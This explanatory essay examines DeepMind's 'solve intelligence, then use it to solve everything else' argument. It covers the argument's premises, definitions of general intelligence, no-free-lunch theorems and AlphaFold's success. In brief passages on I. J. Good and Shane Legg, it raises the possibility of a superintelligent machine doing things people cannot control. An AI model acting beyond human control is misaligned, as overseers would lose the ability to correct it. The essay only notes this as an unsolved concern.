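# "Solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else": the argument for building general AI

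## What does the argument say, and where did it come from?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company, in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014. The founders hoped to advance science and medicine by solving intelligence first. In a conversation at Stanford in June 2026 that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled the business plan he had pitched to the few venture capitalists then working in Britain: "step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else." He said people were quite confused, but the founders meant it.

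The slogan sums up an argument for building general AI first and then using it to solve other problems. Different people usually work on cancer, the climate and the nature of time, but they all rely on human intelligence, which is limited. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine 1843, explains why a machine might do better. Skull size and the body's energy supply limit what a brain can do, whereas an intelligence that ran on computers could grow with the number of processors. It could work on every problem at once, and faster than people do. On this view, someone who wants to see cancer cured should at least consider working on AI instead of cancer.

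### The terms

Hassabis explained at Stanford that by "solve intelligence" the founders meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Hodson defines it by performance, as a program that can perform intellectual tasks as well as a human or better. Hassabis's definition requires the full range of abilities, so a system that could beat most people at most tasks would still fall short of it if it lacked one, such as the ability to come up with a new scientific theory. In 2015, IBTimes UK reported, Hassabis also described general AI much more loosely as "a process that automatically converts unstructured information into actionable knowledge", which a decent search engine already does partly.

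A specialised, or narrow, system is built and trained for one kind of task. Hassabis's example at Stanford was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its engineers gave it hand-written rules of thumb for judging a position and enough computing power to search through enormous numbers of moves. Hassabis, then a student, was more impressed with Kasparov, who competed on an equal footing with a supercomputer and could use the same brain to speak five languages, drive a car and take part in politics, while Deep Blue could only play chess. Falling Walls' *How Deep Learning Can Give Birth to General Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point with a later IBM machine, Watson, which was astonishingly good at certain problems but nothing like a general AI.

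An objective is a measurable quantity that a system learns to raise or lower. Games already have one, the score, and Hassabis gives this as one of his reasons for starting with them. DeepMind's first big result was DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the 1970s. It began with Pong, which has two bats and a ball. DQN received the 20,000 or so pixels on the screen and no information about where the ball was or how fast it was moving. It learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying things out and doing more of whatever raises the score. For what felt to Hassabis like six months, and may have been two, it lost every game 21–nil to the built-in opponent while the company's money ran down. Then it won a point, and some time later it was winning games.

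The learning method in this work was general in that it worked on many games without anyone rewriting it. It did not produce general AI, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network was a specialised player. Hassabis always presented the games as practice. "Games are just our training domain," he told the writer Martin Ford, in an interview that Packt published. The aim was to find general algorithms that would also work on real problems, many of which have no score.

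### From the last invention to the business plan

The idea that one machine might take over the rest of invention is much older than DeepMind. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set it out in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

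Good's argument assumes a machine that exceeds all human ability and goes on to improve itself. DeepMind's two-step plan might work with a machine no better than a good scientist, if it were quick and cheap to copy. But DeepMind's founders knew Good's stronger version well. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (Ferriss, 2026), Mallaby says that a 2009 talk by Legg brought about the company's founding. Legg argued in the talk that stronger algorithms, more online data and more powerful computers were leading towards an intelligence explosion, that superintelligence would arrive in 2030, and that it might do things people could not control. When somebody in the audience asked how to stop it, Legg, half laughing, asked the question back, and the problem of control that Good's proviso had raised 44 years earlier was still unsolved.

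Hassabis had been thinking along these lines since well before the talk. According to Hodson, he told Suleyman while still at school that the world needed grand simulations to model its complex dynamics and solve its toughest social problems. In 1998 he started a games studio, Elixir, and tried to build such a simulation as a game, *Republic: The Revolution*. It proved harder to program than he had expected, and Elixir released a pared-down version to lukewarm reviews. In 2005 he shut the studio and began a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg. Nothing in Hodson's account shows that Hassabis drew a lesson from the game's failure, but the two-step plan can be read as a response to it: after failing to model a complicated world by hand, he would build something to do the modelling. Even on that reading, a disappointing video game is weak evidence for a theory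 of scientific progress.

DeepMind's name first appeared in public in August 2010, on a slide at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference for people who took an intelligence explosion seriously. Hassabis's talk was called "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". He said some researchers had tried to write down all the rules a thinking machine would need, but the mind was too subtle for that. Others wanted to reproduce the brain's physical networks in digital form, which he compared to trying to understand Microsoft Excel by examining a computer's transistors. He proposed borrowing the brain's broad methods instead, such as replaying experiences during sleep and deriving general principles from them. The talk was about how to build a general AI. He had little need to explain what to do with one to this audience, since the conference also included talks such as "AI against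 Aging".

According to Hodson, Hassabis also used the lecture as a pretext to get a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference, after spending a year trying to get an invitation. Thiel had said at the conference the year before that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long, since the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. Thiel put in £1.4m of the £2m that DeepMind raised. David Gammon, another financier whom Hassabis courted, told Mallaby that there was "a deeply religious aspect to AGI" and that it was a matter of finding God's algorithm. The early funding is therefore little evidence of how persuasive the argument was, because it came, or nearly came, from people who already believed the conclusion, while ordinary investors were confused.

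The business plan contained the reasoning that the slogan leaves out. Barrington summarises it in *The Infinity Machine by Sebastian Mallaby (2026)*, a reader's review of Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which drew on long access to Hassabis. According to the plan, society's problems were getting harder faster than people were getting better at solving them. Examples included keeping the banks stable after the 2008 crash and feeding a growing population. The plan described an "ingenuity gap" between the complexity of the problems and the limits of the human brain, and concluded that "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) is the solution to this problem".

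The argument depends heavily on what "ingenuity" means. The phrase "ingenuity gap" was already the title of a 2000 book by the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon, who thought the ingenuity running short included the social kind that goes into institutions and laws. The banking crisis is therefore a weak example of a shortage of brainpower. A cleverer analyst might have seen it coming, but a plan to build a better analyst assumes that people would act on the analysis.

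Mallaby quotes another line of the plan in *The Infinity Machine*, an extract from the book in UX Magazine. In it, the founders listed the hypothesis "that language is intelligence expressed" among ideas they considered influential but mistaken. Hassabis regarded language as a system of symbols that could not teach a machine to be intelligent on its own. He thought a machine would have to act in the world, through a robot body or in something like a game, to understand what a glass weighs or why it smashes. He has since told Mallaby that he misjudged this, and that language turned out to contain more information about the world than he had supposed. The error did surprisingly little damage to the plan, because the case for building general AI first had never depended on any particular way of building it. That also makes the case rather hard to test against the history of the technology.

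### What "everything else" meant

After Google bought DeepMind, Hassabis presented the plan to large audiences, and the strength of his claim varied with the occasion. In *Google's Intelligence Designer (2014)*, a profile from MIT Technology Review, he said that AI would "really accelerate progress in solving disease" and in other matters where progress was slow. On this version of the claim, AI would help people reach sooner what they would reach anyway. The following year, at a Google event that IBTimes UK reported, he compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme, with more than 100 research scientists working on AI. The comparison fits the building of general AI fairly well, since both are large, expensive efforts with one goal. It fits the rest of the plan less well, because NASA did not expect reaching the Moon to solve everything else.

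The three founders were more cautious when they wrote together. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) described a world facing "increasingly complex, interdependent and urgent challenges". They wrote that they would like to think AI could contribute by adding to people's collective capacity to extract insight from data and by helping them invent new technologies. They warned that human-level AI was not imminent and that the remaining technical problems would take a generation of talented researchers to solve. This is recognisably the ingenuity gap argument, but they now described AI as a contribution rather than "the solution", the business plan's term.

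The full claim returned in February 2016, when Clemency Burton-Hill interviewed Hassabis for the Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, shortly before DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Hodson quotes Hassabis's list of the fields he expected general AI to master: "cancer, climate change, energy, genomics, macro-economics [and] financial systems". Hassabis said these had grown so complex that even the smartest people would struggle to master them in a lifetime. He said DeepMind was working on what was potentially "a meta-solution to any problem", which is probably the clearest short statement of the argument from those years. A meta-solution produces solutions, so someone who can get one has little reason to spend a career on a single problem.

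That list doesn't quite match what Hassabis now says he had in mind. At Stanford he said that by "everything else" he meant science and medicine, "the big questions in science, all of them". He told Fortune that solving scientific problems was the main use the founders intended. Physics had been his favourite subject at school, and he wondered about the nature of time and reality. There were too many such questions for one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would help the best scientists make faster progress on all of them. He also said at Stanford that the second half of the plan is now much broader than science and medicine and includes productivity and many other things.

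The argument was already broad in 2016, when macroeconomics was on the list, and if Barrington's summary is right, the 2010 business plan included banking and food. It seems that the founders promised a great deal from the start, and that Hassabis cared most about science and medicine. Those are also the parts he has tried to work on personally while running the company.

Hassabis was also drawn to AI for reasons that weren't practical. He hoped that building an artificial mind would help explain the natural one, including consciousness, creativity and dreams. He told Mallaby that when he reads scientific papers at night, from ten until four in the morning, he feels reality "screaming at me" to understand it, and that understanding it would bring him closer to what he would call God. He said at Stanford that he would have found a way to work on AI, at a university or elsewhere, even if DeepMind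 had come to nothing. These motives don't count against the argument, but they gave its best-known advocate other reasons to like its conclusion.

An argument of this form can also be made for almost any goal, including earning a profit. In May 2019 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which became DeepMind's main rival, was asked at an event in San Francisco how his company would make money. He said he had no idea. OpenAI had made its investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman said that they could laugh, but that he really believed it.

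This is DeepMind's plan with profit in place of physics, and people understandably found it funny. Companies make money all the time without first building a general AI to advise them. OpenAI did so itself the next year, when it began selling access to GPT-3, a language model that it did not call a general AI. A scientist could make the same objection to DeepMind's plan. Researchers who want to cure a disease can work on it now, with whatever instruments and specialised software suit it. DeepMind itself later took this approach to protein structures with AlphaFold. People who recommend building general AI first therefore have to show that working on each problem directly would fail, or at least be much slower.

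## What has to be true for the argument to work?

The claim that direct work would fail, or take much longer, is one of six premises that connect the two steps of DeepMind's plan:

1. There is one general ability, intelligence, and people can build a machine that has it.
2. The ability carries over to scientific problems that nobody trained the machine on.
3. Lack of this ability is what holds those problems up.
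4. Specialised systems cannot solve the problems, or could do so only much later.
5. People can direct the general system to the problems safely.
6. The gain is worth the cost and the risk.

If all six are true, building general AI first is a sensible plan. But the slogan can mean several things, and they don't all need the same premises. The necessity claim is that solving some major scientific problems requires general AI. The sufficiency claim is that general AI would solve them. The speed claim is that general AI would solve them much sooner than specialised systems and human researchers would.

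| Premise | Necessity claim | Sufficiency claim | Speed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One general ability that people can build | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| 2. It carries over to new problems | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| 3. Lack of it holds the problems up | It must be one obstacle | No other obstacle may be decisive | It must cause much of the delay |
| 4. Specialised systems fail or lag | They must fail | Not needed | They must lag |
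| 5. People can direct it safely | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| 6. The gain is worth the cost and risk | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

The necessity claim could be true even if general AI were impossible, in which case the problems would stay unsolved. Without the first two premises, then, it gives no reason to build anything. All three claims are predictions, so none of them needs premise 6, but a recommendation to build general AI does.

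Proponents of the argument move between these claims. Taken literally, "use it to solve everything else" is a sufficiency claim. The business plan's "ingenuity gap" is closer to a necessity claim, since it describes problems outgrowing the human brain. Hassabis made a claim about speed when he told MIT Technology Review in 2014 that AI would accelerate progress against disease. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he expects AI tools to make scientists perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient over the next decade or so, while people continue to supply the hypotheses. This is also a claim about speed, but it doesn't require general AI.

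Even if AI will speed up science, it doesn't follow that we should build general AI first, because building it also takes time. If general AI takes 20 years to build and then cures a disease in two, building it first is faster only if direct work on the disease would have taken more than 22 years.

Premises 3 to 6 depend largely on facts about particular problems, such as whether a field needs more ideas or more experiments. Premises 1 and 2 are about intelligence itself, and people have argued about them with some precision.

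### Is there one general ability?

Three years before DeepMind existed, Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had tried to define such an ability exactly. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected informal definitions of intelligence, summarized them as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed that definition as an equation.

An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins the best plan is always to guess one head, which wins half the time, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess. Almost any task fits this form. The agent's universal intelligence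 is its weighted score over all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence score, and π is the agent.
- μ is a single environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
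- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a ten-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a twenty-bit description.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. In an intelligence test, the expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next one.

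Nobody can compute the score, mainly because of K. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for its job, you would have to check that no shorter program does the same job. Some shorter programs run for a very long time and others never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for telling which ones will stop. A tester can at best approximate the score on a sample of environments. Legg and Veness tried to do this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), when Legg was already at DeepMind.

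Still, Legg and Hutter could rank some agents by argument alone. Deep Blue scores very low because it earns rewards at chess and almost nowhere else. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher, because it will pick up some regularities in many environments. They were unsure how well people would score, because much of the brain processes information from the human senses, which makes it "quite specialised". They wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as people. AIXI, an ideal agent of Hutter's that considers every environment it might be in, gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it.

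The choice of reference machine matters a great deal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that an unlucky choice can bring AIXI's score as close to the minimum as you like, and that for any agent a computer can run, some choice brings that agent's score close to the maximum. The proofs use machines that give a huge weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed rule, and gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. Leike and Hutter concluded that the score is "entirely subjective". These machines are contrived, and Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But in 2015 there was still no principled way to say which machines are natural.

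The preference for simplicity also has critics. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the measure's breadth but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weighting. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. This is a serious drawback if the aim is to solve biology. The genome of even a very small bacterium contains hundreds of thousands of bits, so an agent could score near the top and still be useless at modelling cells.

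The measure gives "general ability" a definite meaning, but it doesn't show that a single ability produces the score, just as a decathlete's points total doesn't show that a single athletic ability produces the results in all ten events.

Psychologists have had the same trouble with people. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a general intelligence, g, to explain it. Language models show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor, one number per model, accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reports that one number predicts a model's scores well but can't describe the model fully. Another analysis of much the same data found a second dimension,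 "Claudiness", which is high for models that are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics, as Anthropic's Claude models often were.

Part of the pattern arises because newer models tend to score higher across benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the July 2026 scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation, but release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. After Zhu removed the effect of date, the factor's share fell to about 60%. Several factors also predicted a model's score on a left-out benchmark slightly better than a single factor did, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best.

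Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, warns against confusing g as a statistical summary of scores with g as a real capacity that causes them. He also found that the main factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from the year ending in March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 on, when companies had begun to build models that reason at length before answering. However, the later group contained only four models, too few to show a trend.

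Companies train each new model on more of everything, so the scores could rise together even if the abilities were separate. Separate abilities might not hurt DeepMind's plan, because a system with fifty of them would serve as well as a system with one general ability, as long as developers could build in all fifty. But "solve intelligence" would then be fifty jobs instead of one, and each new science might add another, so there would be much less reason to do it first.

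### What the "no free lunch" theorem rules out

The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in 1997, seem to rule out a general learner. Roughly, if you average over all possible problems and count each one equally, every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen.

To see why, suppose that a program has studied some data and must now answer yes or no in three new cases. There are eight possible sets of right answers. A program that says yes to all three gets one and a half right on average over the eight sets, and so does a program that gives any other combination. Studying the data doesn't help, because the average gives all eight sets equal weight, whatever the old cases looked like.

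The theorem therefore holds only under an unusual condition, which Igel and Toussaint state exactly for search problems in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Every problem in the set must be equally likely, and shuffling any problem's values among its inputs must produce a problem that is also in the set. Temperature maps of Europe fail this test, because after shuffling the readings, neighbouring towns no longer have similar temperatures and the result isn't a weather map. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

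Legg and Hutter gave a similar answer to critics who said the theorem made universal intelligence impossible. They said it didn't apply to their work because they hadn't weighted environments equally. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that equal weighting was only a mathematical tool and was never meant to describe the real world. But he adds that people who use algorithmic complexity to refute the theorem have simply assumed that some problems are more likely than others. Pointing out that the world isn't uniform doesn't tell anyone which method suits it. So the theorem allows a learner to be good at most real problems, but the learner's designer has to be right about what those problems are like.

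Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that real data compress well, which random data almost never do. They also rearranged tables of data, on matters such as airline delays, into images and trained computer vision networks on them. The networks learned from these images even though the tables had no spatial structure. Language models were biased toward simple patterns even before training. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems share a good deal of simple structure, and that this is why one kind of network now does work that used to require many kinds. This is a good reason to think that one learner can cover a wide range of subjects, though a specialist may still do better at each.

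### LeCun and Hassabis

Both points came up in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who had long led AI research at Meta, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." His example was chess, which people play badly because they lack the memory and speed to search through enough moves.

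Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, because no learning method is best for every problem. His point was about what a system could learn in principle. He regards the brain and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. As for chess, he found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented the game at all.

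LeCun and three co-authors replied in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They denied confusing universal intelligence and general intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses it, to mean adapting to any computable task given time and resources. They think people can do neither, because a person with limited time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people feel general only because they can't see the rest.

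LeCun's side is more convincing on the Turing machine point. An old laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but nobody expects it to cure cancer. A system that could learn almost anything with unlimited time may still learn little in ten years. LeCun's view that human intelligence is specialised was hardly new to DeepMind, since Legg had called the human brain "quite specialised" in 2007.

But the two-step plan only needs a machine that can learn the problems scientists care about, not every computable problem, most of which interest no one. People have learned chemistry, geology and number theory with one kind of brain, so Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is a better argument than his remark about Turing machines. Goldfeder and colleagues want something rather similar. Their "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" could learn to beat people at anything people can do, and could also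 learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learned. Such a machine would work very well as step one of DeepMind's plan.

The two sides disagree about whether one system should do all the work itself. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI asked to "fold proteins and fold laundry" would match a specialist at either. The tasks compete for the system's capacity, and training on one can make it worse at another (negative transfer). Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold.

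Hassabis gives a possible answer to this in his interview with Manyika. He says the brain can learn almost anything, especially since people can build tools to help them. Nobody can work out a protein's shape by looking at its sequence, but people built AlphaFold to predict the shape from the sequence. A general AI could build specialised systems in the same way, so it would only need to be very good at engineering.

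### Would it work on problems nobody trained it on?

Premise 2 requires more than a versatile learner. DQN had a score to learn from in every Atari game, and the vision networks that Goldblum and colleagues tried on airline delays had plenty of past delays to train on. A scientist with an open problem has no set of right answers to learn from, and has to make progress using existing knowledge and a few new observations.

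Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but this is weak evidence that learning one task helps them with the rest. As Krakauer notes, the models train on overlapping data, and companies tune them for tests they already know about.

In the interview, published in early 2026, Hassabis proposes a cleaner test, in which the answer couldn't already be in the training data. Researchers would train a system only on knowledge from before 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thought the answer was "clearly no" for the time being. He also complained that models which solved Mathematical Olympiad problems could make mistakes in elementary mathematics if the question was worded slightly differently. If a change of wording can make a system fail, it is hard to be confident that it could develop a whole new science.

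Either result could mislead. Far less text survives from before 1910 than developers normally use for training, so a system might fail because it had too little data. General relativity is also a favourable case for pure intelligence, because mathematicians had already worked out the geometry and astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. A system that passed would have done so mostly by reasoning, and it might still get stuck in biology, where more of the answer may depend on experiments that nobody has done.

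The argument also requires both premises to use the same definition of general AI. On Hassabis's strict definition, premise 2 is true almost automatically, because a machine that couldn't make discoveries in an unfamiliar field wouldn't count as general AI. Premise 1 is then the difficult one, and in Kahn's *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026), Hassabis says that the systems of January 2026 were "nowhere near" that standard. On a looser definition, such as a high average on benchmarks, premise 1 is easy to defend but premise 2 becomes doubtful.

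### Protein folding in 2010

Suppose someone had applied the argument to protein folding in the year DeepMind started. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists had been trying for about forty years to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. An average protein has roughly 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, so no computer could try them all. It looked like a problem that might need a greater intelligence.

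Nobody could have checked premises 1 and 2, because there was no general AI to try on proteins. Premise 3 was partly true, because researchers lacked a good enough method and a very intelligent machine might have found one. But they were also short of data. Hassabis says in the interview that the roughly 150,000 known structures available to AlphaFold were "just about enough", and in 2010 the public archive held fewer than half as many. Structural biologists had to produce the rest slowly, with very expensive equipment. A better method might have needed fewer structures, but no one knows how many fewer.

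Premise 4 failed for protein structure prediction. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a specialised system, predicted protein structures accurately enough for biologists to use, so the necessity claim was false for this problem. The speed claim was also false. A biologist who had decided in 2010 to wait for general AI would still have been waiting in January 2026, when, according to Kahn, Hassabis thought it was another five to ten years away. The sufficiency claim was not refuted, since a general AI, had one existed, might well have solved the problem. Premises 5 and 6, about safety and cost, were not tested, because nobody had a general system to direct.

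Premise 4 could still be true of other problems. Before using today's AI on a problem, Hassabis looks for a vast number of possible answers, a clear objective, and enough data or a simulator. Protein folding had all three by 2020. Someone who thinks general AI should come first now has to find important problems that don't, and explain why specialised systems won't solve those too, given that AlphaFold solved a problem people had failed to solve for decades.

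## Why could AlphaFold succeed without general AI?

Biologists can read a protein's sequence of amino acids cheaply from the gene that encodes it, but they need an experiment to find its shape. Usually they grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the shape from the pattern the rays make. Kahn (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, cites an estimate of about 12 months and $120,000 per structure. By 2020 biologists knew of more than 200 million proteins and had structures for fewer than 200,000.

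Researchers had good reason to think a computer could fill the gap. In his 1972 Nobel lecture, the chemist Christian Anfinsen argued that a protein's sequence determines its shape, because the chain settles into the arrangement with the lowest free energy. Free energy combines the attractions and repulsions within a system with the effect of disorder, and a system left alone at a steady temperature moves towards the state where its free energy is lowest. A protein has far too many possible shapes to find that state by trying them at random, yet proteins fold in milliseconds, so something must guide the folding.

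Some researchers tried to simulate the physics, but this took enormous computing power and rarely worked on larger proteins. Others looked for clues in evolution. Suppose that across hundreds of related proteins, positions 12 and 80 always have opposite charges, but which one is positive varies. Opposite charges attract, so the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. Statistical methods for finding such pairs improved greatly from about 2010, and in 2017 Jinbo Xu and his colleagues in Chicago improved them again with deep learning, which uses neural networks of many layers.

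A competition called CASP has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures nobody has published, and assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. The main score, GDT-TS, is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. If the percentages are 60, 80, 100 and 100, the score is 85. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), by Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 round, explains that a prediction scoring about 20 is largely random and one scoring about 50 has the overall shape right. It also reports that progress largely stalled between 2002 and 2016.

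DeepMind won in 2018 with the first AlphaFold, but its predictions matched X-ray results in only about three of 104 cases. John Jumper, a physicist who had worked on protein simulation, then took charge of the team and started the design over.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the new system starts from a single amino acid sequence and searches databases for related proteins. The system then lines up their sequences in a table so that matching positions fall in the same column. This table, called a multiple sequence alignment, contains traces of mutations that occur together. The team built one of the databases for this purpose, and it covers 2.2 billion sequences. The system can also use the known structures of a few related proteins, if there are any.

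The first part of the network, the Evoformer, works on the alignment and a second table, which has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. In each of 48 successive blocks, it uses each table to update the other. The designers arranged the updates around triangles. If amino acid A is 5 Å from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 Å apart, so the entries for two sides of a triangle help correct the entry for the third.

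The structure module then turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and turns them until they form a protein. It can temporarily break the chain to correct one region without moving the others. The system feeds the result back through the whole network, for a total of four passes.

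The network has to learn how to do this from examples. It predicts a protein whose structure is known, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the network slightly to reduce it. The main measure is the frame-aligned point error, which in simplified form is:

FAPE = average over all k and i of min(c, |p(i,k) − t(i,k)|)

- k is one of the amino acids, and i is one of the atoms.
- p(i,k) is the predicted position of atom i, measured from amino acid k and relative to the direction in which k faces.
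- t(i,k) is the position of the same atom in the experimental structure, measured in the same way.
- c is a cap, so that a few badly misplaced atoms don't dominate the average.

The measurement starts from each amino acid in turn, so the protein's overall orientation doesn't affect it. The measurement also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image, which a list of distances can't do.

The network learns some other tasks at the same time, such as filling in letters in the alignment that are hidden during training. It also learns to predict how accurate its answer will be at each amino acid, with a score out of 100. Biologists need this confidence score because they have nothing to check the prediction against when a protein's structure is unknown. The score had a correlation of 0.76 with true accuracy on 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data.

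The training structures came from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive, and all predated May 2018. Jumper and colleagues put the number of different proteins with known structures at around 100,000. Hassabis's figures of 150,000 and 170,000 are higher, presumably because the archive contains many near-duplicates. To get more training data, the team used a trained network to predict structures for 355,993 more sequences and kept the confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of its examples from these predictions and the rest from the PDB. Each training run took about eleven days on 128 of Google's specialised processor cores.

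At CASP14, the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 Å along the protein's backbone, leaving out the worst-placed 5% of each structure. That is less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 Å. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 Å. AlphaFold 2's median GDT-TS score was 92.4.

The results were so good that Lupas, one of the assessors, wondered whether the team had cheated. His group had X-ray data for a protein whose structure they had failed to solve for almost a decade, and they offered it as a test because there was no known answer to leak. Lupas told Kahn that with AlphaFold's prediction as a guide, the structure "just fell out within half an hour". Lupas and colleagues concluded that AlphaFold could deduce the structure of most proteins that have a settled shape. It did not show the steps by which a protein folds, how it changes shape as it works, or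 what it binds to.

### Hassabis's three conditions

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) used protein folding to illustrate his three conditions: a vast number of possible answers, a clear objective, and enough data or a simulator.

Protein folding certainly meets the first, since a typical protein has far more possible shapes than Go has positions (about 10¹⁷⁰). AlphaFold does search, in a sense, but it improves a single candidate rather than trying the shapes one after another. To follow this process, Jumper and colleagues extracted a structure from each of the network's 48 blocks on each of its four passes. For one protein, the right shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a very difficult protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, the network rearranged the pieces for many blocks before it settled on a shape.

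The other two conditions do more to explain AlphaFold's success than the vast space does. A vast space is a reason brute force fails, but it doesn't make a problem easier for AI. AI can also be useful without one. Hassabis's lecture includes DeepMind's work on identifying eye disease from retinal scans, where there are far fewer possible answers.

AlphaFold barely met the data condition. At Stanford, in the conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis said that most people had expected to wait another ten or twenty years for enough data and the right algorithms. There was no good simulator to supply the missing data. But the amount of data needed depends on the method. According to TBPN Digest's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50 year biology challenge* (2025), a summary of an interview, an outside group found that AlphaFold 2 trained on 1% of the data still beat the first AlphaFold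 trained on all of it. A problem that lacks enough data today might therefore meet the condition later without new experiments, if someone designs a better network.

The clear objective helped the researchers as well as the network. Jumper had previously worked on simulations that were impractical to test properly. At DeepMind, according to the Association of Marshall Scholars' *The prediction problem*, he could see each day whether the predictions were getting better. CASP then assessed the predictions independently. John Moult, who co-founded the competition, told Scientific American in *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* that DeepMind had picked a problem where it could show success or failure "in a clean way".

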